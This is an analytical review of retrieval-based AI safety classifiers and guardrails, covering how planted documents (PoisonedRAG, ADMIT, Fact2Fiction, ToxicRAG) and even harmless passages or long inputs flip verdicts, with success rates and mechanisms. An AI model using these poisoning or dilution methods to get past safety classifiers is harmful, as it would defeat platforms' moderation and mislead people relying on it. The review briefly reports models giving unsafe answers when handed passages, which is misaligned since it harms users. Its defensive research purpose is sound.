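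Even the larger gains may not come from the policy text alone. Without a policy, the judge gives only the practical score, so the two versions reach their verdicts by different rules. The debate without a policy is also a weak baseline, because a single reasoning judge does better in nearly every comparison. On these three benchmarks, adding the policies mostly brings the debate up to that judge's level. CourtGuard's overall lead comes from other benchmarks, such as XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. With GPT-OSS-20B, CourtGuard scores 0.97 on XSTest and the reasoning judge scores 0.91.

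The policy seems to help much more when the labels follow it. In another test, three people used the MLCommons policy to label 850 responses to jailbreaks and ordinary requests. CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them on 91.4%, compared with 78.8% for the reasoning judge. This test is closer to the situation of a platform that wants to enforce its own rules, so it is better evidence for retrieval than the benchmark averages. But a more elaborate system of voting models reached 91.9% without retrieving any policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B reached the same figure when given the whole MLCommons policy.

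None of these experiments compares retrieved clauses with the full policy in the same debate. Suleymanov and colleagues condensed the 53-page MLCommons standard to five pages before putting it in the corpus, and five pages would fit in a prompt. The results therefore give some support to reading a policy when making a decision, but they don't show that retrieval is the best way to supply it.

### Replacing the policy

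The main attraction of CourtGuard is that an operator can give it a different policy. Suleymanov and colleagues tested this by replacing the MLCommons text with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism and having CourtGuard classify 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It got 90 right without any retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B also got 90 right, while the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B got 86. The four-edit difference could easily be chance, and the score of 86 suggests that the ordinary model could already recognise vandalism fairly well, so a policy that contradicted its usual classifications would be a harder test.

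The paper attributes the result solely to the change of policy. But its sample outputs include the verdict "vandalism", which is not an option in the judge's standard instructions, so the instructions evidently changed too. The standard instructions also name the OpenAI and MLCommons policies and set thresholds for hacking and physical harm. An operator with a new kind of rule would have to rewrite the instructions as well as the policy, which is still far less work than retraining.

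One of the sample verdicts also shows why citations need checking. It lists three Wikipedia policies as retrieved, although the researchers describe adding only the one on vandalism. The other two names may come from that policy's text or from the model's training. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the citation with the retrieved text, if the system records both.

In a second test, CourtGuard applied European privacy and copyright law to 33 difficult cases, and a legal expert agreed with it in 31 (93.9%). However, the expert was reviewing CourtGuard's finished reasoning, and people tend to agree more readily with an argument they are shown than they would if they had to decide the case first.

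The deliberation takes time because two rounds of debate and a judgment require five model calls, and the judge has to write at least 300 words. The models also run with some randomness (a temperature of 0.7), so the same advert could get a different verdict on a second run under an unchanged policy. An auditor would need to run each item several times to find out what a rule change did.

### Rules for an agent's actions

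*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents that shop, edit websites or manage customer records. The system uses a language model to extract rules from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, turns them into logical formulas and groups them by the kind of action they govern. When an agent is about to delete data, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules on deletion and checks the facts each one depends on, such as whether the user gave consent. It then combines the results, giving some rules more weight than others, and returns a verdict with a list of violated rules.

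Chen, Kang and Li measure rule recall, the share of violated rules that a guardrail correctly reports, alongside accuracy. When they gave the general-purpose model GPT-4o the complete policy and asked for a verdict, its accuracy was about 75%, but it named only 31.5% of the violated rules. Many of its correct verdicts evidently came without the correct reasons, so an appeal or audit based on the cited rules would have gone wrong. ShieldAgent's accuracy was about 91% and its rule recall was 90.1%.

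ShieldAgent also did better than a method that checks every rule in turn. It wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of safe cases and took just over 30 seconds per case, compared with 15% to 18% and more than 75 seconds for the other method. This supports retrieving rules more directly than the CourtGuard results do, although ShieldAgent and the method it was compared with also differ in how they check each rule.

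The benchmark suits ShieldAgent because Chen, Kang and Li created its unsafe cases by attacking an agent until it broke rules they had extracted from policies. ShieldAgent was still 4 to 9 percentage points more accurate than GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail for agents, on three benchmarks by other teams, but those comparisons do not include rule recall. Policy changes also take effect less immediately than with gpt-oss-safeguard, because an operator who edits the handbook has to extract the affected rules again before the change can affect verdicts. The first set of extracted rules may not fully capture the original policy, so ShieldAgent refines them repeatedly and allows human experts to correct the result.

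## The case against retrieval: planted documents can reverse a verdict

New library entries change Class-RAG's verdicts within hours, and they would do so even if someone with a stake in the verdict, such as a herbal seller, had added them. Critics of retrieval therefore argue that anyone who can write to the corpus, or to a website from which the platform collects evidence, can change verdicts without access to the model.

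The experiments behind this objection mostly involve question answering and fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with retrieved evidence. They therefore apply most directly to checking whether the herbal tablet works. They do not cover false labels in an example library or false clauses in a policy library, which are usually harder for outsiders to plant.

### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever has to return it for the target item, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. Suppose an attacker wants the verdict y* for item x and adds a text p to the corpus D. The conditions are then

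$$p\in R_k(x;\,D\cup\{p\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x,\{p\})=y^{*}$$

In the second condition, the model reads p alone. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the wanted answer by itself is more likely to produce it alongside other texts.

The attacker's chance of success is roughly the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{success})\approx P(p\text{ retrieved})\times P(y^{*}\mid p\text{ retrieved})$$

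If the search returns a fake clinical trial for 90% of the seller's adverts, and the model accepts the trial in half of those cases, 45% of the adverts get through.

Zou and colleagues tested planted texts on question answering, with 100 questions from each of three collections and corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question, they planted five false texts, and the retriever returned five texts in total. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Across eight models, the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever or the model.

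Two of their comparisons show why both conditions matter. Planted texts that only repeated the question always reached the model, but they produced the attacker's answer just 2% to 6% of the time. Other texts contained the false statement but not the part that helped the retriever find them. On one collection, the retriever still returned nearly all of these texts, and the attack always worked. On the other two, it returned 48% and 36% of them, and the attack's success rate fell to 69% and 57%.

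The high success rates are less surprising given that the model was answering from documents that were almost all false. The attack planted five texts and the prompt had room for only five, so the model had little or no genuine evidence to set against them.

### Why a verdict is a different target

A fact-checker can usually retrieve accurate sources as well as planted ones. A search for evidence on the herbal advert would probably return several pages explaining that no herb cures diabetes, and the seller's fake trial would have to outweigh them. An attack that works only when planted documents fill the prompt would often fail here.

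Verdicts are easier to change than answers in one respect. Someone who attacks a question-answering system needs the model to give one particular wrong answer. A claim has only two definite verdicts, supported and refuted, so the wrong one is the one the attacker wants. The attacker may only have to change a decision that was already close.

### False evidence beside genuine evidence

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether planted text can change a verdict when the model also reads genuine evidence. Their attacker could add one to five short passages per claim but had no access to the fact-checker's model or retriever. Each passage had to read like ordinary prose, without gibberish or explicit instructions.

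A language model wrote the passages. The researchers tested each one on a stand-in fact-checker, alongside genuine evidence for the opposite verdict, and had the model revise it if the verdict did not change. This is a stricter test than Zou and colleagues' second condition, because the passage has to outweigh contrary evidence. Even so, 65 of 100 claims needed no more than five attempts, and each successful passage cost about one US cent on average.

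Wu and colleagues used 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER (general knowledge), Climate-FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims) and HealthVer (health claims, many of them about COVID-19). Before the attack, half of the claims had the verdict "supported" and half "refuted". An attack succeeded only if it switched the verdict from one to the other. Eleven models served as fact-checkers: five open, three commercial and three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

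The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 86% with less than one planted passage per million in the corpus. The 86% seems to come from the easiest setting for the attacker, with five passages planted and five retrieved, where the model again reads almost nothing but false text. The "one per million" figure is true of FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which search 5.4 million passages, but not of SciFact, which has only 5,183. It also understates the attacker's influence, because five planted passages can make up half of what the model reads when ten are retrieved.

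The settings with ten retrieved passages are therefore more informative:

| Models | One planted, five retrieved | One planted, ten retrieved | Five planted, five retrieved | Five planted, ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50% | 56% | 90% | 80% |
| Reasoning | 48% | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| Commercial | 37% | 39% | 84% | 65% |

(The last two columns give the paper's own summary figures. The first two are averages of its individual results. For five planted among ten, the individual results average slightly more than the summary figures, at 81%, 71% and 69%.)

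A single false passage among ten changed the verdict about half the time, which supports the critics more strongly than the 86% does. It may have outweighed the nine genuine passages because not all of them bear on the claim, and some may only share its subject. That may also explain why retrieving ten passages instead of five gave no protection against a single planted one. Passages ranked sixth to tenth are usually less relevant, so they may have added little contrary evidence.

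The effect of planted passages on GPT-4o, in some settings the strongest of the attacked models, varied widely by subject. With one planted passage among ten, its verdict changed for 21% of the claims in HealthVer, 40% in Climate-FEVER, 44% in FEVER and 48% in SciFact. With five planted passages, the rates rose to between 59% and 82%.

HealthVer is the closest of the four to the herbal advert. Across all 11 models, one planted passage changed 40% of the verdicts on HealthVer claims, and five passages changed 73%. The claims are public ones about health, such as whether pets spread COVID-19, so the figures do not carry over directly to a system that classifies patients' scans or medical records.

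Retrieval did little to limit the attack. When the system fetched ten passages, the planted ones were almost always among them. With five, keyword search still returned all the planted passages, but a dense retriever called Contriever returned only about half of those aimed at HealthVer claims. Wu and colleagues attribute the variation on HealthVer to typing errors and informal wording in its claims. An operator could hardly rely on Contriever to miss planted passages, since another version of it returned about 95%.

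There are two reasons to treat the exact rates with caution. Success was measured against the fact-checker's verdict on the untouched corpus, which was not necessarily correct, so a few "successful" attacks may have corrected a mistake. The rates also combine attacks in both directions, and one direction may be easier than the other. The herbal seller needs a refuted claim to become supported, while a competitor trying to get an insulin pen blocked needs a supported claim to become refuted.

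### Why false evidence worked better than instructions

An attacker could also plant a passage containing an instruction to return a certain verdict. Wu and colleagues compared their attack with this method, with PoisonedRAG and with CorruptRAG, another team's attack, in which the planted text says that the contrary evidence is out of date. The table gives the success rates against GPT-4o with ten retrieved passages, first for one planted passage and then for five.

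| Planted text | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6%, 6% | 15%, 5% | 18%, 9% | 16%, 11% |
| CorruptRAG | 16%, 31% | 24%, 31% | 50%, 51% | 49%, 58% |
| PoisonedRAG | 19%, 49% | 22%, 43% | 28%, 75% | 37%, 62% |
| ADMIT | 44%, 63% | 21%, 59% | 48%, 82% | 40%, 67% |

Plain instructions planted in documents worked poorly, probably because an order in the middle of a retrieved document looks out of place, and a model can ignore it and still do its task. False evidence is much harder to ignore because the task is to judge the claim by the evidence, so a model that accepts a fabricated trial is doing what its operator asked.

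Some models ignored planted instructions, but a single planted instruction changed between 31% and 50% of the verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. In Zou and colleagues' question-answering tests, planted instructions succeeded 62% to 93% of the time against PaLM 2, though they had little genuine evidence to compete with.

Some of the gap may also come from how Wu and colleagues tested instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants the verdict "refuted", but the planted instruction is to answer "supported". If the experiment contained the same mistake, the instructions were weaker than they should have been. The paper also doesn't report how often the retriever returned the planted instructions.

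CorruptRAG did slightly better than ADMIT on three of the four datasets when the attacker could plant only one passage. ADMIT's advantage came mainly from planting more passages. Several pieces of false evidence can support each other, while repeating the claim that other sources are outdated adds little.

*What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers took 1,336 questions that require several facts to answer, and changed the supporting text so that it led to a wrong answer. Some versions were complete, with relevant pieces that supported each other, while others had a key piece removed or a key term made vaguer. On questions from one of the two sources, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer 86.5% of the time with the complete false text and 52.2% of the time with a piece missing. When irrelevant text made up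 three quarters of the prompt, the rates were 78.2% and 43.2%.

The difference was much smaller for some other models. For Llama 2 13B, the rates without irrelevant text were 78.2% and 76.9%. The result suggests that an attacker gains by supplying a complete story, but it does not show that models respond to coherence as such, because removing a piece also makes the wrong answer harder to work out.

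Wu and colleagues compared only attacks, so their results don't show how often a harmless extra passage would have changed the verdict. But plain instructions succeeded only 6% of the time on FEVER, and that rate should have been higher if GPT-4o's verdicts often changed by accident. Most of ADMIT's 44% success rate on FEVER is therefore probably due to the attack. The evidence is weaker for HealthVer, where one instruction succeeded 15% of the time and one ADMIT passage 21%.

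### What the model already knows

ADMIT worked best on claims the model knew little about. In one test on FEVER, Wu and colleagues sorted claims by whether the model's own answer, its verdict given genuine evidence and the correct label agreed. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when all three agreed, and 75% of the time when the model's own answer conflicted with its verdict given the evidence. It succeeded 98% of the time on claims that neither the model nor the evidence could settle, compared with 63% on the ordinary mix of claims.

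This matters for adverts because the most useful evidence is often about things missing from a model's training data. That data probably covers diabetes well enough for the model to treat a herbal cure as doubtful, but it may include nothing about a tablet that went on sale last month, not even whether it is a registered medicine. The model would therefore be less likely to reject a false document about the tablet. Retrieval is also most valuable for recent and obscure facts like these, so it is hard for an operator to give up.

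Reviewers may not notice when an attack succeeds. Wu and colleagues report that in every successful attack, the model's explanation supported the false verdict and showed no sign of manipulation. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe explanations that included doubts about the evidence even though the verdict had changed, so a careful reader might catch some cases. But a platform that checks only whether each verdict has a coherent explanation would miss most successful attacks.

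The models in these tests received only the text of each passage, without the publisher, source or date that real fact-checkers can use. They could not check whether a passage that cited a health authority really came from one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Several text-based defences they tried reduced the attack's success rate but did not stop it, and information about sources might be more effective.

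The models are also old, since none dates from later than early 2025. Newer ones may resist better, although size alone made little difference. With one planted passage among ten, ADMIT succeeded 55% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 53% against one with 70 billion.

### Fact-checkers that split up a claim

Researchers began planting false evidence to mislead fact-checkers before PoisonedRAG. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) among earlier work that used language models to write the false text. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) then drew up a taxonomy of ways to manipulate a fact-checker's evidence.

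According to Wu and colleagues, that taxonomy also counts an attack as successful if it leaves the system without enough information for a verdict. ADMIT's main results exclude such cases, but when Wu and colleagues included them in a test on FEVER with five planted passages, the success rate rose from 81% to 91%. The higher figure matters if the platform blocks only adverts whose claims are refuted, because the herbal seller then just has to create enough doubt. If the platform sends undecided adverts to a reviewer, he gains only a delay, so the lower figure matters more.

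He and colleagues attacked a newer kind of fact-checker, which splits a claim into smaller questions and searches for evidence on each. Their example is the claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. False reports that confirm the letter do not answer the question of where the story first appeared. Genuine evidence shows that the story came from a satirical website, which is enough to refute the claim.

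Splitting claims gives some protection against attacks that target only the claim as a whole. When planted texts made up 8% of the evidence collection, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 57.4% of the time against a simple system, compared with 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact, which both split claims.

Fact2Fiction regains the lost effectiveness by splitting the claim in a similar way and supplying false evidence for each part. The attacker also submits the claim first, reads the system's reasons for its verdict, and then plants evidence that contradicts them. When planted texts made up 1% of the collection, this attack succeeded 42.4% of the time against DEFAME and 46.0% against InFact, about as often as PoisonedRAG did with eight times as much planted text.

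Reading the explanations raised the attacker's success rate by up to 12.4% when the attacker could plant only a few texts. Explanations that help an honest seller appeal therefore also help a dishonest one work out which evidence to fake, and a platform that published less detail would hinder both.

The test claims came from AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its evidence comes from Google searches, so it resembles the open web more closely than ADMIT's fixed collections do. But each claim has its own small collection, and the 1% is the planted texts' share of that collection, whereas ADMIT plants five passages among millions. The success rates of the two attacks are therefore not directly comparable.

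### One document per target

The latest of these attacks, described in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), returns to question answering and limits the attacker to one document per question. Each document presents the false answer as a recent change to earlier belief, so the attacker can acknowledge the genuine evidence and still contradict it. Against four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on one set of 100 questions, 74% to 80% on a second and 61% to 63% on a third.

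PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document per question, succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time in the same experiments. On the first set of questions, one of its planted documents ranked first in the search 90% of the time, compared with 47% for ToxicRAG, but the higher rank evidently did not make up for its documents being less convincing.

Although the attacker wrote only one document for each question, the model could read several planted documents when answering it. For the first set of questions, the corpus held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the researchers added the planted documents for all 100 questions at once, so nearly half of the corpus was false. On average, 47% of the retrieved texts were planted, and at least some of them must have been written for other questions. Such documents may have displaced genuine evidence even when they did not mention the attacker's answer.

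The attack did worst on the third set, which had 9,139 genuine passages and was closer to a real corpus. Its lead over the best rival attack was also only 0 to 4 percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, and the attacks were not always tested on the same questions, so differences this small mean little.

The researchers also enlarged the corpus for the second set of questions in steps, from 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents. ToxicRAG's success rate varied less with corpus size than CorruptRAG's did. The largest corpus was only about 2% of the full collection.

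## The case that no attacker is needed: harmless documents also change verdicts

An attack such as ADMIT needs somebody to write a false passage and get it into the corpus. But some critics of retrieval think a safety classifier may change its verdict whenever the text around an item changes, even if that text is accurate, harmless and found by an ordinary search. If so, an operator who keeps every false document out of the corpus still has an unreliable classifier.

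Most of the evidence concerns guardrails that receive documents meant for another model. With the shop's writing assistant, for example, the guardrail receives the assistant's encyclopedia paragraphs along with the request for an advert. Those paragraphs should not change the verdict.

### Five guardrails and five Wikipedia passages

*RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She et al., first published in October 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which were given the same instructions as Llama Guard. The researchers used keyword search to find five English Wikipedia passages for each of 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. Each guardrail judged every query once alone and once with its passages. The models ran with almost no randomness (a temperature of 0), so chance should account for few of the changes in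 verdict.

For the test on responses, eight language models answered the queries with the passages in context, producing 54,179 responses. Each guardrail then judged every response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. The response was identical both times, so only the passages could have changed the verdict.

For the queries, the passages flipped 3% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the guardrail, with a mean of 10.9%. On average, 72% of the flips were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong, and the share of harmful queries that the guardrails passed as safe rose by 7.3 percentage points. For the responses, the passages flipped 5% to 15% of verdicts, with a mean of 8.4%. The responses had no ground-truth labels, so the researchers inspected 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail, and found that 64% were negative. The share was 80%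 for Llama Guard 4 but 33% for Llama Guard 3, where most of the flips were corrections.

Llama Guard 4 did worst on the queries. It changed its verdict on 24 of every 100 harmful queries, and 90% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. The rest went the other way, so overall it missed roughly 19 more harmful queries per 100 than before. At 10,000 harmful requests a day, that would be about 1,900 more missed each day.

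This one model accounts for about half of the average rise. The other four average a rise of about 4 points, which is still large for a safety system. With that increase, a classifier that normally misses 5% of harmful items would miss almost twice as many.

An operator can't avoid the problem by choosing the guardrail that is most stable on queries. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five on queries but the least stable on responses, while Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries but the most stable of the Llama Guards on responses. The results also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 flipped least on responses by Google's Gemma 7B, and gpt-oss-20B flipped most on them.

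### One passage is enough

Long prompts do not seem to be the main cause, because fetching fewer passages helps little. She and colleagues repeated the tests with one, three, five, eight and ten passages and found that a single passage was enough to cause most of the flips. gpt-oss-20B's flip rate on responses rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight. For the other guardrails, extra passages added only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

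Irrelevant passages also changed verdicts. When the researchers replaced the search results with five random Wikipedia passages, verdicts on queries flipped less often for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more often for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more often for Llama Guard 2. On responses, random passages lowered the flip rate of four of the five guardrails by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Relevance therefore accounts for some of the flips, but most still occur when the passages are irrelevant.

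Better retrieval helped a little. The dense retriever Contriever caused fewer flips than keyword search for all five guardrails on queries and for four of them on responses, but many flips remained.

Some of the flips may come from the standard template that held the passages, which begins with an instruction to answer the question from the model's own knowledge and the documents below. The tests compare a bare query only with a template containing at least one passage, so they can't separate the two effects. A template effect would fit the finding that the first passage matters much more than the next nine. Running the template with no passages would settle the point. The distinction makes little difference to an operator whose application sends this kind of prompt to a guardrail, since the verdict changes either way.

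### A pull towards "safe"

A consistent shift towards "safe" would be more dangerous than changes in both directions. To look for one, She and colleagues ran the same test on 1,569 safe queries. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, and this time only 33% of the flips were negative (from safe to unsafe). Most flips therefore went from unsafe to safe for both harmful and safe queries. The passages led to missed harm in the first group and fewer false alarms in the second.

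The researchers call this a benign-context bias and offer two untested hypotheses. Guardrails may have learned to associate encyclopedic writing with safe content, or a more complicated prompt may lower their confidence and make them default to "safe".

The direction of the flips is weaker evidence than it looks. A guardrail that already labels most harmful queries unsafe has few "safe" verdicts on them that could flip to "unsafe", so even random changes would mostly go towards "safe". The safe queries came from two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Guardrails wrongly block more of these than of ordinary requests, so more of the verdicts can be corrected to "safe". For responses, a tendency towards "safe" is hard to see, since 46.5% of the 200 flips that the researchers inspected, on harmful and safe queries together, went from safe to unsafe.

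A larger test from August 2026 strengthens the evidence for the pull and suggests another cause. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful and harmless texts in Wikipedia articles and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They first removed any Wikipedia text that a set of guardrails had flagged as unsafe. Their 15 set-ups include newer guardrails, such as YuFeng-XGuard, released in 2026, and strict and loose settings of the same model. The table shows seven of the set-ups.

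| Guardrail | Harmful texts caught, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless texts passed, 256 and 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 81%, 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 67%, 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% | 85%, 95% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83% | 78% | 70% | 32% | 89%, 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 92%, 98% |
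| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 93%, 99% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% | 84%, 57% |

Across all 15 set-ups, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. In 11 of them, the guardrail also passed more of the harmless texts, which is what a bias towards "safe" would produce. The other four, including WildGuard, often failed to give a readable verdict on the longest inputs, which the researchers counted as an error.

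The column for 1,024 words comes closest to a prompt with five Wikipedia passages. At that length, the best guardrails lose two or three points, while both Llama Guards lose about 30. Extra text therefore does not inevitably disturb a language model's verdicts, and gpt-oss-safeguard largely resists the effect at the lengths that retrieval usually produces.

Chen, Wu and Hu attribute most of the loss to dilution, meaning that the harmful text makes up a smaller share of the input as the input grows. As a control, they lengthened the input by filling it with copies of the harmful text, which avoided dilution. Detection then fell by 18 points instead of about 50. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, when the model produces its verdict. In the six guardrails they examined, the weight on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original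 level, and the scores for "unsafe" fell relative to those for "safe". When they hid the surrounding text from the models in long inputs, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

Dilution could explain why one passage is enough to change a verdict, because adding a 170-word passage to a 15-word query reduces the query to less than a tenth of the text. It doesn't explain why nine more passages made so little difference in the earlier study. The query's position may partly explain that. The retrieval template puts the query at the end, after the word "Question", whereas the LongGuard texts could be anywhere, and guardrails generally detected them better at the beginning or end than in the middle.

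The effect of the surrounding text's relevance probably depends on the guardrail. Both studies found that random text disturbs Llama Guard 4 more than related text does, and found the opposite for OpenAI's open models. They clearly differ only on Llama Guard 3. In the LongGuard tests, guardrails caught slightly more harm when the surrounding text was on the same subject, perhaps because it kept the focus on the risky topic.

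### Models that answer questions

Harmless passages can also change how the model behind the guardrail behaves. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, with and without five Wikipedia passages. The passages markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without passages and 9.2% with them.

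Harmful information in Wikipedia does not fully explain the unsafe responses. Only 5.3% of the searches returned a passage that two other models both labelled unsafe, and when all five passages were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time. One model turned an article about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading a pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their training, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

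An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources. A model that treats a request as a summarising job may put helpfulness first. The effect varied widely. With safe passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, while Gemma 7B's fell from 3.4% to 2.2%. Gemma also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, which makes its lower rate less reassuring.

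A later experiment controlled the documents more carefully and only partly confirmed the finding. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic but without the answer, and random safe documents. Every model gave unsafe responses most often when the answer was available. Documents on the same topic but without the answer raised the rate clearly for Qwen 2.5 and slightly for Phi-4, but the other three models stayed at or below their rate with no documents. Some of the passages that An and colleagues counted as safe may therefore have contained useful parts of an answer.

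Adding random documents made all five models safer, though not necessarily by helping them detect harmful requests. A model asked for bomb-making instructions and given an article about birds may respond only that the article doesn't contain any. Guardrails don't get this protection because they are supposed to judge the request rather than answer it, but random passages still changed their verdicts.

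The two problems can also occur together. An application that gives the same passages to the model and its guardrail may make the model more likely to give a harmful answer and the guardrail less likely to detect it.

### More reasoning, a new prompt or smaller pieces

She and colleagues tried two general remedies. They first let gpt-oss-120B reason for longer before giving a verdict, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on responses. Negative flips became a smaller share of all flips on queries, but the model still missed more harmful queries with passages than without them. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out.

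Other results also give little reason to expect longer reasoning to help much. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guardrails on the same data with and without written reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy, although Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to make a difference. In the LongGuard tests, gpt-oss-safeguard and GuardReasoner-8B both reasoned before answering. The first still performed well, but the share of harmful texts that GuardReasoner-8B caught fell from 88% to 45%.

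The other remedy was a revised prompt, which warned the guardrail that the message might contain retrieved documents and told it to ignore them. Flip rates fell for three of the five guardrails on queries and for all five on responses, but the share of negative flips on queries rose for four of the five.

A guardrail can therefore become less safe even as its flip rate falls. Suppose that documents flip a guardrail's verdict on ten out of 100 harmful queries, with seven negative flips and three positive ones, so it misses four more queries than it would without documents. If the new prompt prevents two of the positive flips and none of the negative ones, the flip rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the guardrail now misses six more queries than it would without documents. An operator who tests such a prompt needs to count missed harmful queries as well as flips.

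Splitting the input works better. Chen, Wu and Hu cut long inputs into pieces of 64 to 512 words, had the guardrail judge each piece separately, and labelled the whole input unsafe if any piece was judged unsafe. When they adjusted the piece length to the guardrail and the input, the average F1 score of six guardrails on harmful texts rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Guardrails that were already robust gained little.

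More pieces also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 4% of inputs with four pieces and 47% of inputs with 64. The main benchmark probably understates this problem, because guardrails had already filtered its Wikipedia text. But F1, which also reflects false alarms, still rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when the surrounding text came from real chat conversations.

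Splitting can also separate a statement from the context that changes its meaning. Zhang and Wan (2026) address this in *RST-Guarder* by working out how the parts of a long response relate to one another and then combining their safety scores accordingly. They report better detection and fewer false alarms on long responses with several existing guardrails.

### Keeping the documents away from the guardrail

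The simplest reply is that a guardrail usually doesn't need the documents. The shop's application can send the customer's request to the guardrail before fetching any paragraphs, and later send the finished advert with the original request. She et al. treat this arrangement as normal and use it as their baseline. It requires nothing extra and removes every verdict flip they measured. On this view, their study describes a fixable mistake in how some applications connect their parts.

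The reply works only where the operator controls those connections. A company may run its guardrail on a gateway through which many applications send finished prompts to a model. The gateway has to find the request inside each prompt, which it can do reliably if the applications mark the documents in a fixed format.

Some requests also cannot be understood without the documents. "Carry out the steps in the second document" is harmless or dangerous depending on what that document contains. An operator may want to screen the documents themselves, since a retrieved page can contain harmful material or instructions aimed at the model. A guardrail can check each document separately, but this can miss a danger that arises only when the request and the document are combined.

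In other tasks the classifier has to read two texts and judge how they relate, such as whether an answer agrees with the passage it came from. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested this with kNNGuard, which compares a model's internal response to an input with its responses to 50 stored examples of each class. Its AUROC was 0.99 for inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.56 for those over 1,000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

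Part of this drop may be unrelated to length, because the short stored examples all came from one of the benchmark's six datasets. Adding longer examples from two of the others raised the score to 0.85 for inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, but only to 0.61 for longer ones. kNNGuard also uses a separate embedding model that reads only the first 256 tokens. In every input over 1,000 tokens, the passage took up all 256, so the embedding model never received the question or the answer.

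Classifiers that retrieve examples, rules or evidence for their own use are in the same position, since they need the text to do their job. The flip rates of general-purpose guardrails do not directly apply to these classifiers, because the classifiers' prompts present the retrieved text as something to use. Irrelevant text can still impair them, however. Class-RAG did worse with four unhelpful examples than with none.

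## Does the classifier obey what it retrieves?

A moderator notices that the classifier has passed one of the herbal seller's invented diaries and adds it to the example library, labelled "unsafe". The classifier then blocks the next diary. If the moderator had clicked "safe" by mistake, the same mechanism would have let the next diary through. With x for the new diary and e for the stored one, a classifier that always follows its examples satisfies both

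$$g(x,\{(e,\text{unsafe})\})=\text{unsafe}\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x,\{(e,\text{safe})\})=\text{safe}$$

Supporters of retrieval rely on the first equation, because a new entry is useless if the model sticks to what it learned in training. Critics reply that if the first equation holds, so does the second. Real classifiers follow retrieved text only some of the time, and how often seems to depend on their training and on whether the text favours a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

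### A library with every label reversed

The most direct test comes from Class-RAG, which retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples to help classify each item. Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the library and deleted the written explanations. A harmless prompt was therefore accompanied by two similar harmless examples labelled "unsafe" and two harmful ones labelled "safe".

With the correct library, Class-RAG misclassified only three of about 17,000 test prompts. After the swap, it changed its label from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of the harmless prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of the harmful ones.

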